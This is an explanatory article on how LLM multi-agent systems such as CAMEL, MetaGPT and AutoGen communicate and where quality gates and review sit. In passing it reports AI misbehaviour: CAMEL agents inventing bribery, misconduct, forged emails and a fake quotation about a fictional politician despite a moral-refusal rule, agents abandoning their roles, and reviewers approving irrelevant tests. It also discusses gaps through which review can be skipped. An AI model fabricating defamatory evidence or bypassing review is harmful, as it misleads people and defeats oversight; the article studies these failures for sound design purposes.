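# Communication Topology and Quality Gates in LLM Multi-Agent Systems: Free-Form Conversation and Fixed Pipelines with Review

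## Agents, communication topologies and quality gates

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. An agent is an LLM that works in a loop and has a role, a memory and usually tools, such as web search or a command line. According to the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), in each turn of the loop the agent combines a new observation with its memory, reasons, plans, acts through a tool, and stores the outcome for the next turn. A multi-agent system is two or more agents that exchange messages or files to complete one task. For example, one agent might write a program while another tests it. A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input.

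Designers of LLM multi-agent systems have to decide how the agents communicate and who checks their work. Three designs from 2023 show the range of options. In CAMEL, two agents converse freely. In MetaGPT, agents pass documents through a pipeline modeled on a company's standard operating procedures. In ChatDev, agents converse within fixed phases. The choice affects how reliable the result is and whether designers can guarantee a review before the system acts.

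### Who can read whom

A communication topology is a graph of which agents can read which other agents' output. Each agent is a point, and an arrow from A to B means B can read A's output.

In a chain, each agent reads only the output of the one before it. In a star, a central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which do not communicate directly with each other. The central agent is often an orchestrator, which assigns work and combines the results. A full mesh connects every pair of agents, so nine agents have 36 connections, compared with eight in a chain or star. A layered graph arranges agents in stages, each reading the output of the stage before, often with a single agent at the end to merge the answers. With a shared message pool, agents post to and read from a common store, so they do not need to address messages to specific agents.

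Papers sometimes give the same topology different names. In the "chain" of *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), each agent sees the answers of all earlier agents. The "complete graph" of *Enhancing Multi-Agent Communication through Attention Steering with Context Relevance* (2026) joins every pair of agents by a one-way arrow and runs the agents in order, which produces the same graph. Readers who want to compare results therefore have to check which agents are connected and in which direction. These connections show only which messages are possible. *MESA* (2026), a study of which channels most need protection, points out that the declared graph does not determine which messages actually shape the final output.

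### Order and message form

The workflow, as distinct from the topology, is the order in which steps run and the conditions for moving from one to the next. The agent at the centre of a star can question its workers all at once, question them one after another, or decide each time whom to ask, and the graph stays the same. Writers often conflate the two, as when *ST-EVO* (2026) describes a chain as agents arranged "sequentially as a workflow". This is partly understandable, because a graph can limit the order of steps. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses graphs without loops, in which an agent waits until every agent it reads from has answered. But these graphs don't specify when to stop or what happens after a failed check.

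A third choice is the form of the messages. Agents can write free prose, fill in a record with fixed fields, or edit a common document. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) illustrates the effect of this choice with an exact calculation. Nine workers vote yes or no, three leads collect three votes each, and the leads report to a root that announces the verdict. If each lead passes on its count of yes votes, the root recovers the majority of all nine. If each lead passes on only its own group's majority, with the same reporting structure and order, the verdict changes for 54 of the 512 possible vote patterns. With workers that err independently 20% of the time, losing the counts raises the error rate from 1.96% to 3.02%.

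The effect also appears outside arithmetic. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) analysed the designs that automated searches had tried and discarded, and found that more specific prompts and explicit slots for passing context improved results about as much as the choice of communication structure did. An experiment that changes the graph, the order and the messages together therefore cannot show that the graph caused the result.

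### Quality gates

A quality gate is a check that work must pass before the next step or before execution. Execution is the step at which output takes effect, such as running code, sending a payment or merging a change into the shared codebase. Some writers use "gate" more narrowly. For example, in *VReAct*, a proposal for building checks around agents, Afoud and Wu (2026) use "gate" only for checks done by ordinary program logic and call a model that does the checking a "judge".

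A fixed rule needs the least computation of any checker. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), the rule is a function that takes a proposed tool call and the current state of the database and returns "allow" or "reject" without using a model. Such a rule always gives the same answer to the same input but, as Afoud and Wu note, it passes any error its author did not write a check for. When the work is code, running it or its tests shows how it behaves in the cases tested. A model or a person can judge things no rule expresses, such as whether the evidence supports a conclusion, though a person takes longer.

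Where a rule would do, using a model's judgement instead may add running time without improving results. *NOMOS* (2026) compared rules compiled from an airline's written policy with a model that read the dialogue and checked each action. Task success did not differ significantly, but the model added 74% to the running time. Agreement among many models is also no substitute for a test. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 agents, some instructed to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular security flaw. A single empirical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

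When a model does the checking, it matters whether it is reviewing its own work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 ways of checking across seven current coding models. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, some designs rejected an agent's first claim to be done and sent it back to recheck its own work. The best of these raised accuracy by 6.0 percentage points, and designs of this type cost 1.60 to 1.76 times the baseline. A separate critic with no memory of having done the work raised accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 points, at 1.13 to 1.25 times the baseline cost.

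Gates also differ in what happens when a check fails. A blocking gate stops the work, while others attach a comment or let the work through after a set number of tries. Many systems combine these responses. In *Discovery Agents for Real-Time Analytics* (2026), errors block generated code and warnings let it run with a caveat. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), on in-car assistants, sorts the findings of its 25 rule-based gates into hard and advisory. A model may dismiss an advisory finding, but a hard finding always forces a revision.

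Finally, a gate can come before or after execution. Only a gate before execution can prevent harm, so *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) requires human approval for irreversible actions by default and holds reversible ones in a buffer. A gate after execution can check what happened, which helps when a tool call times out and the agent cannot tell whether the action went through. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), agents that retried without checking produced duplicate effects at a rate of 72% on one customer-activation task with severe faults. Checking the external system's state before retrying cut the rate to 20%.

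### When review is certain

Review is guaranteed if and only if every path from a proposal to execution passes through the gate. A designer can test this by drawing every route by which an agent's output can take effect, deleting the gate, and checking whether any route remains. If one does, some run can skip the review. A closely related security principle is complete mediation, which *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) applies to agents. It requires a check on every access, not only the first, so approval of one version of a file does not cover the next.

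The condition restricts which agents can execute actions but not how they communicate. Agents in a full mesh can exchange any messages, and review is still certain if only the gate can merge the change or run the command. A pipeline does not meet the condition if a programmer agent partway through it has its own command line.

Gates in real designs also have less obvious gaps. The gate in *Reason Less, Verify More* deliberately lets a call through if the gate itself crashes, to avoid blocking good work by accident. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a staged procedure for coding agents in which a reviewer marks each finding as blocking, serious or an observation. The agent repairs the blocking findings, but nobody reviews the repairs. The workflow also checks for unplanned changes in only one folder, so it doesn't detect writes elsewhere.

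A design without leaks guarantees that a review happens, but not that the review is right. *Agenra* (2026) states this limit explicitly. Its monitor, parts of which are backed by mathematical proofs, confirms that an approval exists and uses it up, but does not check the reviewer's judgement. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a mistaken approval in a team of agents building a file-transfer tool. The reviewer asked for tests of interrupted transfers, but the tester wrote tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them.

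Reviews that correctly check each step can also miss an error in the overall result. For one of Afoud and Wu's test questions, their system had to identify the son of an Italian navigator who explored for England. It split the question into four lookups. The second returned the wrong man, and the third, which built on it, returned James Cook. Each answer had the right type and came from a real source, so it passed the check for its step.

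### A worked example

If each step of a five-step task succeeds with probability 0.95 and one wrong step spoils the result, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.95⁵, or 77.4%. *GraphFlow* (2026) reports a similar success rate of 97.08% for attempts to place an order in a medical records system, which would give about 86% over five such calls.

We now add a gate after each step that catches 80% of errors. Each caught error triggers one retry, which is again right with probability 0.95. The retry is not checked, so the structural condition above does not apply to it. A step succeeds if the first attempt is right, or if the gate catches the error and the retry is right.

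| Arrangement | Calculation | Chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.95⁵ | 77.4% |
| Gate after each step, catches 80% | (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95)⁵ = 0.988⁵ | 94.1% |
| Gate after each step, catches 20% | (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.95)⁵ = 0.9595⁵ | 81.3% |
| One gate at the end, catches 80%, one unchecked rerun of the whole chain | 0.774 + 0.226 × 0.80 × 0.774 | 91.4% |

The 20% row represents a reviewer that shares the author's blind spots. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models this by multiplying the reviewer's catch rate by one minus the degree to which its failures depend on the author's. A reviewer that would catch 80% of errors on its own, with a dependence of 0.75, catches 20%. The formula is an assumption, but *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) reports a measured catch rate of about 20% for the spreadsheet checker in the company's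 own product. That checker, a small, separately trained model, rescued six tasks. In a preliminary run, the model that had written the spreadsheets checked them instead and rescued two.

Using a different model to review work may catch more errors than using the model that wrote it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs. Two reviews by the model that wrote them, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. Song could not rule out that the different model was a better reviewer. Different models are also not fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often.

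The single gate at the end does well in the table because it can send the whole job back. It needs one review instead of five, but more rework raises the average number of step runs to about 5.9, compared with 5.2. A final gate that can't send work back is nearly useless. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), false figures planted in a pipeline survived in 60.7% of cases with no check, 58.4% with a final check that no agent could act on, and 16.2% with gates between the steps.

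All these figures assume that errors are independent, which is most doubtful for retries. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) cites a coding agent that solved 76.1% of its tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three. They are not independent because the task is just as hard on a retry and the failed attempt remains in the agent's context. If a retry in the example worked only half the time, the 94.1% would drop to 85.9%.

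The table also assumes no false alarms. Dastidar gives the general formula for a step of reliability *p*:

*p′* = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*

Here *c* is the share of errors that the gate catches, *r* the share of caught errors that the retry repairs, *f* the share of correct work that the gate flags, and *b* the chance that redoing correct work spoils it. In the example, *r* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.05, so the gate helps only if *c* > *f*, meaning that it flags a larger share of wrong work than of correct work. A 10% false-alarm rate lowers the chain's success rate with the strong gate from 94.1% to 91.9%. At 20%, the weak gate gives no benefit, and the success rate returns to 77.4%. False alarms do much more harm when a gate halts the run instead of ordering a retry. Five such gates, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, would stop 41% of flawless runs.

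Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, measured such rates for six current models on short programs. The models missed only about 1% of buggy programs. They rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 5.9% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. At the higher rate, about a third of all rejections are of correct programs if one program in ten is buggy, and slightly more than half are if one in twenty is, as in the example. Results are worse for hardware code, where Farrag's *RTLReviewBench* (2026) reports that its twelve reviewer models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct designs.

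### The price of a fixed order

A fixed pipeline guarantees review because its designers know every route to execution in advance and can put a gate on each. Because its order is fixed, it cannot adapt when a task unexpectedly needs an extra step or a return to an earlier one. In free-form conversation, agents decide turn by turn what to say and when to stop, so they can add the missing step but can just as easily skip the review. A single gate before execution partly solves this problem. It leaves the agents free up to that point but gives up the checks on intermediate work. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, the rules did not provide for changing the task list during a round of work. The orchestrators added numbered amendments anyway, and the people running the project approved them.

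## CAMEL: two agents in open conversation

Someone using a chatbot for a long task has to keep giving it instructions, which is hard if they don't know the field. In *CAMEL* (2023), Li, Hammoud and colleagues proposed giving that job to a second agent. The person supplies only an idea, and the two agents talk until one declares the task done.

### How a session runs

The person also chooses a role for each agent. In the paper's example, the idea is a trading bot for the stock market, and the roles are a stock trader and a Python programmer. A third agent, the task specifier, turns this idea into a more specific task, in which the bot monitors social media for positive and negative comments about a stock and trades based on the result. The design has no step for the person to approve this version of the task.

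The stock trader is then the "AI user" and the programmer the "AI assistant". The AI user gives one instruction at a time, such as to install the necessary software libraries. The assistant answers with a solution and asks for the next instruction. Both read the whole conversation. If *M*ₜ is the record of all instructions and solutions up to step *t*, the next instruction *I* and solution *S* are

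*I*ₜ₊₁ = U(*M*ₜ)

*S*ₜ₊₁ = A(*M*ₜ, *I*ₜ₊₁)

where U is the AI user and A the assistant. The new pair joins the record and the cycle repeats. The workflow fixes only who speaks next. The AI user decides what the steps are and how many the task needs.

A conversation normally ends when the AI user sends a fixed end-of-task marker. It also ends if the AI user gives no instruction for three rounds, if the assistant starts giving instructions, if either agent reaches its model's context limit, or after 40 messages. The message limit keeps costs down, because the agents reread the whole conversation at every turn and so the cost grows with the square of its length. A 20-message conversation involves rereading 190 messages in total, and a 40-message conversation involves rereading 780.

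### Inception prompting and the critic

All the human guidance in CAMEL comes from three opening prompts, one for the task specifier and one for each of the two speakers. The speakers then prompt each other. Li and colleagues call this inception prompting, and ChatDev later reused it.

The two speakers' prompts are largely alike, and each contains both roles, the task and the required message format. The assistant's prompt includes "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" and a rule to decline instructions it cannot carry out for physical, moral or legal reasons. The AI user's prompt forbids sending the end-of-task marker before the task is solved.

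A model usually follows such rules, but nothing forces it to. In *AutoGen*, a paper on a different system, Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) built a chess game in which a "board agent" checked every move and sent illegal ones back to the player. When they removed the board agent and instead added a reminder to the players' prompts to make legal moves, illegal moves disrupted the game.

CAMEL also has an optional critic, which can be an agent or a person. The critic chooses between the speakers' proposals or comments on them, so the conversation can explore several alternatives. But even the best proposal may be wrong, and the critic is not asked to judge the finished work.

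The stopping rules do not provide a quality gate either. Only the end-of-task marker involves any judgement of the work, and the agent that gave the instructions makes that judgement. The other four rules end the conversation whatever state the work is in. A careful person would review the result before using it, but the design does not require this.

### The 2023 evaluation

Li and colleagues tested CAMEL on 100 general tasks and 100 programming tasks. Both speakers ran on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. GPT-4, a stronger model, condensed each conversation into one final solution, which the judges compared with a single answer from gpt-3.5-turbo. Human participants cast 453 votes on the general tasks without knowing which solution was which. They did not judge the programs, because code is hard for people to assess without running it.

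| Tasks | Judge | CAMEL better | Single answer better | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | People | 76.3% | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| General | GPT-4 | 73.0% | 23.0% | 4.0% |
| Programming | GPT-4 | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% |

The margins are large, and people and GPT-4 broadly agree on the general tasks. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having two agents. CAMEL's solution came from many model calls and a rewrite by GPT-4, a stronger model, while the baseline solution came from one call and wasn't rewritten. The rewrite was meant to hide the conversational format from the judges, which is reasonable, but GPT-4 could have rewritten both solutions. GPT-4 also judged text it had written itself. A single agent with the same number of calls and the same rewrite would have been a better baseline.

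### How conversations break down

Li and colleagues found four recurring failures in the agents' conversations. In role flipping, the assistant starts giving instructions and the AI user carries them out. Sometimes the assistant merely repeats the instruction, or sends an empty reply such as "I will do that" and never does it. The two agents can also get stuck in an endless loop of thanks and goodbyes, and some of these loops continued even after the agents mentioned them in their messages.

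Loops follow directly from the design. Suppose the programmer delivers the last piece of the trading bot and ends, as its prompt requires, with "Next request." The trader replies "That's everything, thank you!" but leaves out the end-of-task marker. The software treats this reply as an ordinary message, so the programmer, which cannot end the conversation, has to answer "You're welcome! Next request." The trader sends thanks again, and the exchange continues until the rule about three rounds without an instruction ends it.

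Role flipping probably has a different cause. Both speakers are copies of the same model reading the same conversation, and they differ only in their opening prompts. Li and colleagues noticed that questions from the assistant contribute to the problem. Once the AI user has answered a few, it has been doing the assistant's job in the recent messages, and the model tends to continue that pattern.

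Newer models still have this problem. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, ran more than 2,500 conversations, mostly between a customer agent and a seller agent, and looked for agents that abandoned their role and took on their partner's. One customer agent began talking like the hotel it was supposed to bargain with. Depending on the model, this happened in 5% to 70% of sales conversations. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed above 60% in every type of sale. Reasoning models averaged 32.8% and other models 37.7%, and more reasoning effort made no difference. On average, the first lapse came at about the eighth turn. All these cases come from conversations that ended in a completed deal, so counting completed deals would not have detected them.

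An explicit instruction to represent only the customer's interests, similar to "Never flip roles!", helped a little. Requiring agents to state their role in a separate field of every message helped much more, lowering the rate to about 9%. That figure covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models because the researchers could not test the fix on Gemini models. The sales setting may overstate the danger for agents with a shared goal. In medical consultations, where doctor and patient want the same thing, fewer models lost their roles.

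### Dice games, a scandal and a square root

*Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (Zhuge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes further CAMEL sessions with the same opening prompts. These sessions are not an independent check, because Li and Hammoud ran them themselves. In one session, two agents wrote a working dice game with a graphical window. In another, the task specifier expanded a request for "a simple dice game" into a game with two dice, a box for the player's name and a welcome image. This game also worked, but the researchers had to make the image with a separate program.

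In a third session, which went smoothly, one agent was paired with a "gossip columnist" and told to find scandals about a fictional politician called John. It invented bribery and sexual misconduct, then emails and financial records that proved the bribery, then a quotation from a political analyst. Zhuge and colleagues present the session as an example of malicious use. The session also shows how little the opening prompts control what the agents write. The agents kept to their roles and the message format, but the rule about declining on moral or legal grounds did not stop them.

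The AutoGen paper reports a test of CAMEL on one maths problem, which was to simplify a product of two fractions containing square roots. CAMEL's two agents played a maths solver and a Python programmer. The task specifier turned the problem into an assignment to write a program that accepts four integers and returns a simplified expression. The agents wrote the program piece by piece, but the code did not run, and the conversation continued without reaching the answer, 5√42/27. A single problem tested by a competitor is weak evidence, but the session shows what can happen when nobody checks the specified task against the original request.

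Wu and colleagues reported that CAMEL failed on most of the problems they tried, mainly because its agents could not run code or use tools. In their own basic setup, one agent writes code and another runs it and returns the result (executable feedback). This setup scored 69.48% on a test of 5,000 competition maths problems, compared with 55.18% for GPT-4 alone. It is also a conversation between two agents, so conversation itself did not cause CAMEL's failures on these problems.

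### Group chat in AutoGen

AutoGen extends open conversation to more than two speakers. In its group chat, a manager repeatedly picks the next speaker, collects that agent's message and sends it to everyone else. Every agent can therefore read every other agent's messages, as in a full mesh, but only one speaks at a time. The manager is an LLM that chooses based on the conversation so far, so the order of speakers can vary between runs.

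In a small trial on 12 tasks, the group consisted of an engineer, a critic who reviewed the code, an executor who ran it, and a stand-in for the human user. With GPT-4, the group solved 11 tasks and a pair of agents solved 9, a difference that could easily be chance. The group also used fewer model calls, 4.5 per task instead of 6.8. Its advantage was clearer in ending conversations. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the pair failed to stop properly on 9 of the 12 tasks and the group on none. When Wu and colleagues reworded the manager's prompt to focus on the task instead of the speakers' roles, the GPT-4 group solved only 8 tasks.

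The group has a critic, but the manager can call on the executor first, so review isn't guaranteed. AutoGen avoids this in another application, which answers questions about supply chains. A "commander" agent sends all code to a "safeguard" agent and runs it only after approval. On 100 tasks, half of them unsafe, the separate safeguard identified unsafe code better than a single agent that both wrote and checked it. The gain in F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 8% with GPT-4 and 35% with GPT-3.5.

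Group chat is still in use, but it is no longer central to the software. VentureBeat quotes Microsoft as saying that AutoGen will receive fixes but no investment in new features. In AutoGen's successor, Agent Framework, group chat is one of several patterns that developers can build into a graph-based workflow (Microsoft, 2026).

### The case for free conversation

The main advantage of free conversation is that nobody has to design a process in advance, which makes it suitable for open-ended tasks. Li and colleagues paired 50 assistant roles with 50 user roles, gave each pair 10 tasks, and generated all 25,000 conversations from a single set of prompt templates. A pipeline built for software projects would be useless for most of those pairs.

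Such conversations are also useful to researchers. They exposed the four failures because the agents were free to commit them, whereas a rigid pipeline would have hidden some. Li and colleagues used CAMEL's conversations, together with single questions and answers in maths and science, to train a small open model, LLaMA-7B. The model's success rate on a set of short programming problems rose from 10.5% to 14.0% on the first attempt, and from 36.5% to 57.9% within 100 attempts.

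Critics object that much of the talk is wasted, and MetaGPT cites idle chatter as one reason to use structured documents. Whether freedom helps may also depend on the model. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared agents that chose their own roles with agents in fixed roles, using a model to score their work from 0.25 to 1. Free choice raised the score slightly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 0.574 to 0.594, but lowered it with GLM-5, from 0.574 to 0.519.

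Dochkina got better results by fixing the order and leaving the roles open. In a trial with eight agents, this arrangement scored 0.724, compared with 0.640 for a central coordinator that assigned the roles and 0.503 for full autonomy. But the fully autonomous agents did not converse. They all acted at once and could not see each other's current work, so their low score is stronger evidence against working without that information than against open conversation.

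CAMEL's developers later added more structure. Their 2025 Workforce system, part of the OWL project, has a planner that divides up the task, a coordinator that assigns the parts, and workers that carry them out. In the original CAMEL, the AI user had to plan the work, direct it and decide when it was finished, while staying in character. The new division of labour suggests that this was too much for one agent, though adding a planner and a coordinator does not in itself add a review step.

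## MetaGPT: a pipeline built on standard operating procedures

In CAMEL, the AI user works out the steps of a job as it goes. Companies usually set the steps beforehand in a standard operating procedure (SOP), which lists who does what, in which order, and what each person must hand over. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) writes the SOP of a software company into the prompts of a team of agents.

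### One request, five roles

The user types one line, such as a request for a Python drawing app. Five agents then work in sequence, and each must produce a particular document or piece of code.

| Role | Must produce |
|---|---|
| Product manager | A requirements document, with goals, user stories (short statements of what a user wants and why), a look at competing products and a list of requirements |
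| Architect | A system design, with a list of files, the data structures and interfaces, and a diagram of which parts call which |
| Project manager | A task list, with one task for each code file |
| Engineer | The code |
| QA (quality assurance) engineer | Unit tests, which are small programs that each check one part of the code, and fixes for any bugs |

The documents for the drawing app, the example in the paper's appendix, don't match the request. The requirements document describes a "color meter", which shows the red, green and blue values of the pixel under the mouse. The architect designed a colour meter and noted that the requirement was clear. The engineer wrote a button that opens a colour picker, and the QA engineer wrote tests for the picker's starting colour and for changing that colour. Yet the appendix ends with a picture of a working drawing app, so Hong and colleagues may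 have mixed documents from two runs. If all the documents came from one run, the user's request was lost at the first handoff and no later agent flagged the error.

### The message pool

MetaGPT's agents publish their documents to a shared message pool, and each agent subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs. The architect, for example, subscribes to the requirements document and can ignore the QA engineer's output. An agent starts work only once every document it depends on is in the pool. This rule keeps the steps in order without a manager like the one that picks the next speaker in AutoGen's group chat.

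Hong and colleagues used the pool so that several agents would not have to ask for the same requirements document and wait for an answer, as they would if they exchanged messages one to one. They added subscriptions because the relevant text gets lost among the rest if every agent receives everything. The pool alone would let every agent read every other agent's output, as in a full mesh, and the subscriptions remove most of those connections.

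### Documents instead of dialogue

Hong and colleagues argue for documents mainly by analogy with the telephone game, in which players whisper a sentence down a line and the last player hears something quite different. They argue that agents distort information in the same way when they pass it on in free conversation. A document with required sections should leave less room for omissions and irrelevant remarks. They also mock the small talk of role-playing agents with an invented exchange in which an architect asks a product manager about lunch.

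The analogy is only partly convincing, because MetaGPT's agents also restate the information at every handoff, from requirements to design to tasks to code. A required format doesn't prevent mistakes in the restating. The message pool probably helps more, because the engineer can read the requirements document itself as well as the architect's version of it, whereas the last player in the telephone game can't check the original message. But the pool doesn't help if the product manager misunderstands the user, because the requirements document will then contain the same mistake.

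The paper has no experiment that changes only the form of the messages. MetaGPT did better than ChatDev in the paper's comparison, but the two systems also differ in their roles and workflow.

### Running the code

In early versions of MetaGPT, agents reviewed code by reading it, and they missed errors. Hong and colleagues blamed hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to state falsehoods with confidence. They therefore added executable feedback, which works as follows:

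1. The engineer writes code from the requirements document and the design.
2. It writes unit tests for the code and runs them.
3. If the tests pass, it moves on to the next task.
4. If they fail, it compares the error with the requirements, the design and the existing code, makes a correction and runs the tests again, with at most three retries.

Running code reveals crashes, missing files and wrong names that a reader can easily overlook. It is less useful for catching misunderstood requirements, because the engineer agent writes both the code and the tests. If the agent misinterprets the requirements and ends a game after two lost lives instead of three, its test will probably also expect two.

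### The 2023 results

Hong and colleagues tested MetaGPT with GPT-4 on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (427). It solved 85.9% of HumanEval and 87.7% of MBPP on the first attempt. Executable feedback accounted for 4.2 and 5.4 percentage points of these scores, respectively.

The paper compares MetaGPT's HumanEval score with OpenAI's figure of 67% for GPT-4 alone, which makes the pipeline look much more useful than it was. In the paper's appendix, GPT-4 alone averaged 81.2% when the researchers extracted the code from its replies. MetaGPT without executable feedback scored 81.7%, a difference of less than one problem. Almost all of the real gain on HumanEval therefore came from running tests rather than from the five roles and their documents. This is not surprising, since each HumanEval problem asks for a single short function, which needs little design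 work.

Whole programs are a fairer test of the roles. Hong and colleagues collected 70 software tasks and used seven, including five simple games such as Snake, for their main comparison. People rated the resulting programs from 1 (doesn't work) to 4 (flawless). Executable feedback raised the average rating for "executability" only from 3.67 to 3.75, but it cut the number of manual corrections per program from 2.25 to 0.83. A correction typically changed up to three lines to repair the kind of error that running a program exposes, such as a faulty import or class name. The feedback raised token use (the amount of text processed) by 27%.

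The seven tasks were probably easier than average. Without feedback, MetaGPT's rating over all 70 tasks was 3.36. Generating a program took under nine minutes and cost $1.12 on average.

To measure the effect of the roles, Hong and colleagues removed some of them and repeated two tasks:

| Agents | Executability (1 to 4) | Manual corrections | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1.0 | 10 | $0.92 |
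| Engineer, product manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | $1.06 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | $1.20 |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | $1.25 |
| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | $1.39 |

The trend is clear, but two tasks are too few to measure how much each role contributes. The trial also left out the QA engineer, the one role devoted to checking. And the engineer alone may be a weak baseline, because it is meant to work from requirements and a design written by other roles. A better baseline would be the same model given an ordinary request for the whole program.

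Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) later ran that comparison independently in *E2EDev*. They asked several systems to build 46 web applications and checked 244 requirements with automated tests that imitate a user's clicks and typing. With GPT-4o, one plain model call fully met 46% of the requirements and MetaGPT met none. With the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 49% and 5%, and MetaGPT cost six times as much. Web applications are a hard case for MetaGPT, whose developers had listed user interfaces among its weaknesses. Self-Collaboration, another multi-agent system, did as well as the plain call with both models, so dividing the work among agents does not by itself explain MetaGPT's result.

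In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), human experts examined MetaGPT's work on a set of AI development tasks. They judged that it met 22% of the requirements, or 7% if a requirement counts only when the ones it depends on are also met. MetaGPT completed no task in full, but its two competitors each completed fewer than 2% of the tasks.

### What the pipeline guarantees

The rule about prerequisite documents guarantees that the architect cannot start before a requirements document exists, but not that the document is right. If the user asked for a drawing app, a requirements document for a colour meter would still let the architect start.

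The pipeline also does not guarantee a review before execution. The engineer runs its own code to test it before the QA engineer's turn, so the code could delete the wrong files before another agent has looked at it. Running the code in a separate, restricted environment would limit the damage.

Executable feedback is a quality gate, but it doesn't block faulty code, because the loop ends after three retries even if the code still fails. A limit is reasonable, since an agent that can't fix a bug might otherwise try forever. The gate could keep this limit and still block if the system stopped after the third retry, reported the failing test and withheld the program until a person had looked at it.

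Some of the checks are also optional. According to *Incremental Development*, a user guide from DeepWisdom, the company behind MetaGPT, the unit-testing phase runs only if the user turns it on. Another setting limits how often the agents correct problems found in a final review of the whole codebase. Without a limit, according to the guide, this review can lead to endless rewriting. Some of the guide's examples set the limit to zero.

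The final review can also be wrong. In one example in the guide, the request was for a version of Flappy Bird "without any obstacles", but the reviewing model told the engineer to add code for generating obstacles, managing them and detecting collisions. It had apparently compared the program with the usual game instead of the request, and following its instructions would have made a correct program worse.

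### When requirements change

Suppose the user of the drawing app wants to add an undo button after the engineer has started coding. In a free conversation, an agent could bring this up in its next message. In MetaGPT, the change has to start with the requirements document, because the design and the task list both depend on it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that users find it hard to interrupt an agent or restart the process from a chosen point.

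The software handles changes between runs instead. According to DeepWisdom, the user starts a new run on the existing project, and the agents add the new requirement to the old documents before they revise the code. In the guide's example, the user adds an enemy to a finished Snake game. The last request for code timed out, but the new requirement was already in the requirements document, so a later run could implement it. Keeping documents preserves the decisions made before a failed step, but the documents and the code may then not match.

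The software discards change requests that are too detailed for the requirements document and the diagrams derived from it, such as a request for a particular function to work in a particular way. DeepWisdom describes the simulated company as a "laboratory project" for showing what the framework can do, not as a tool for production.

A similar difficulty arises if the engineer finds that the architect's design is unworkable, because the engineer's debugging loop changes only the code. *iReDev* (2025), a proposal for agents that work out requirements, calls waterfall processes like MetaGPT's "rigid and linear" because they lack feedback loops. It makes the same criticism of dialogue-based systems, so conversation alone may not solve the problem.

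MetaGPT does not limit designers to a single pass. *Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation* (Ha, Kien and colleagues, 2025) used the framework to build three processes. The waterfall process went through the phases once, the V-model paired each phase with a matching test phase, and the agile process worked in repeated cycles. Each process was run on 11 projects with four models, for a total of 132 runs. Waterfall was the most efficient, while agile produced the best code but used more computation. The requirements were fixed in every run, so the experiment did not test how the processes handle changing requirements, which agile methods were invented to address.

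### AFlow: searching for a workflow

MetaGPT copied its workflow from human companies, but what works for people may not work for language models. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), which several of MetaGPT's developers co-wrote, uses a program to search for a workflow instead. Each candidate workflow is code that calls an LLM one or more times and can contain branches and loops. It can also use ready-made "operators", such as reviewing and revising an answer, running tests, and combining several answers into one.

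The method is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of options and spends more time on promising branches. Here each point in the tree is a complete workflow:

1. Start from a nearly blank workflow and reserve a fifth of the problems for validation.
2. Pick one of the best workflows so far, or the blank one.
3. Have an LLM make one change, such as adding an operator or rewriting a prompt. It can see which earlier changes to this workflow helped and which answers were wrong.
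4. Run the new workflow five times on validation problems and record its average score.
5. Return to step 2, for up to 20 rounds in total.

In step 2, the probability of picking workflow *i* out of *n* candidates is

*P*(*i*) = λ/*n* + (1 − λ) · exp(α(*s*ᵢ − *s*ₘₐₓ)) / Σⱼ exp(α(*s*ⱼ − *s*ₘₐₓ))

where *s*ᵢ is its score, *s*ₘₐₓ is the highest score, λ is 0.2 and α is 0.4. The first term gives every candidate some chance, and the second favours high scores. If scores are in percentage points and there are two candidates, with 90 and 85, the search picks the better one about 80% of the time. The remaining picks keep it from getting stuck on an early success.

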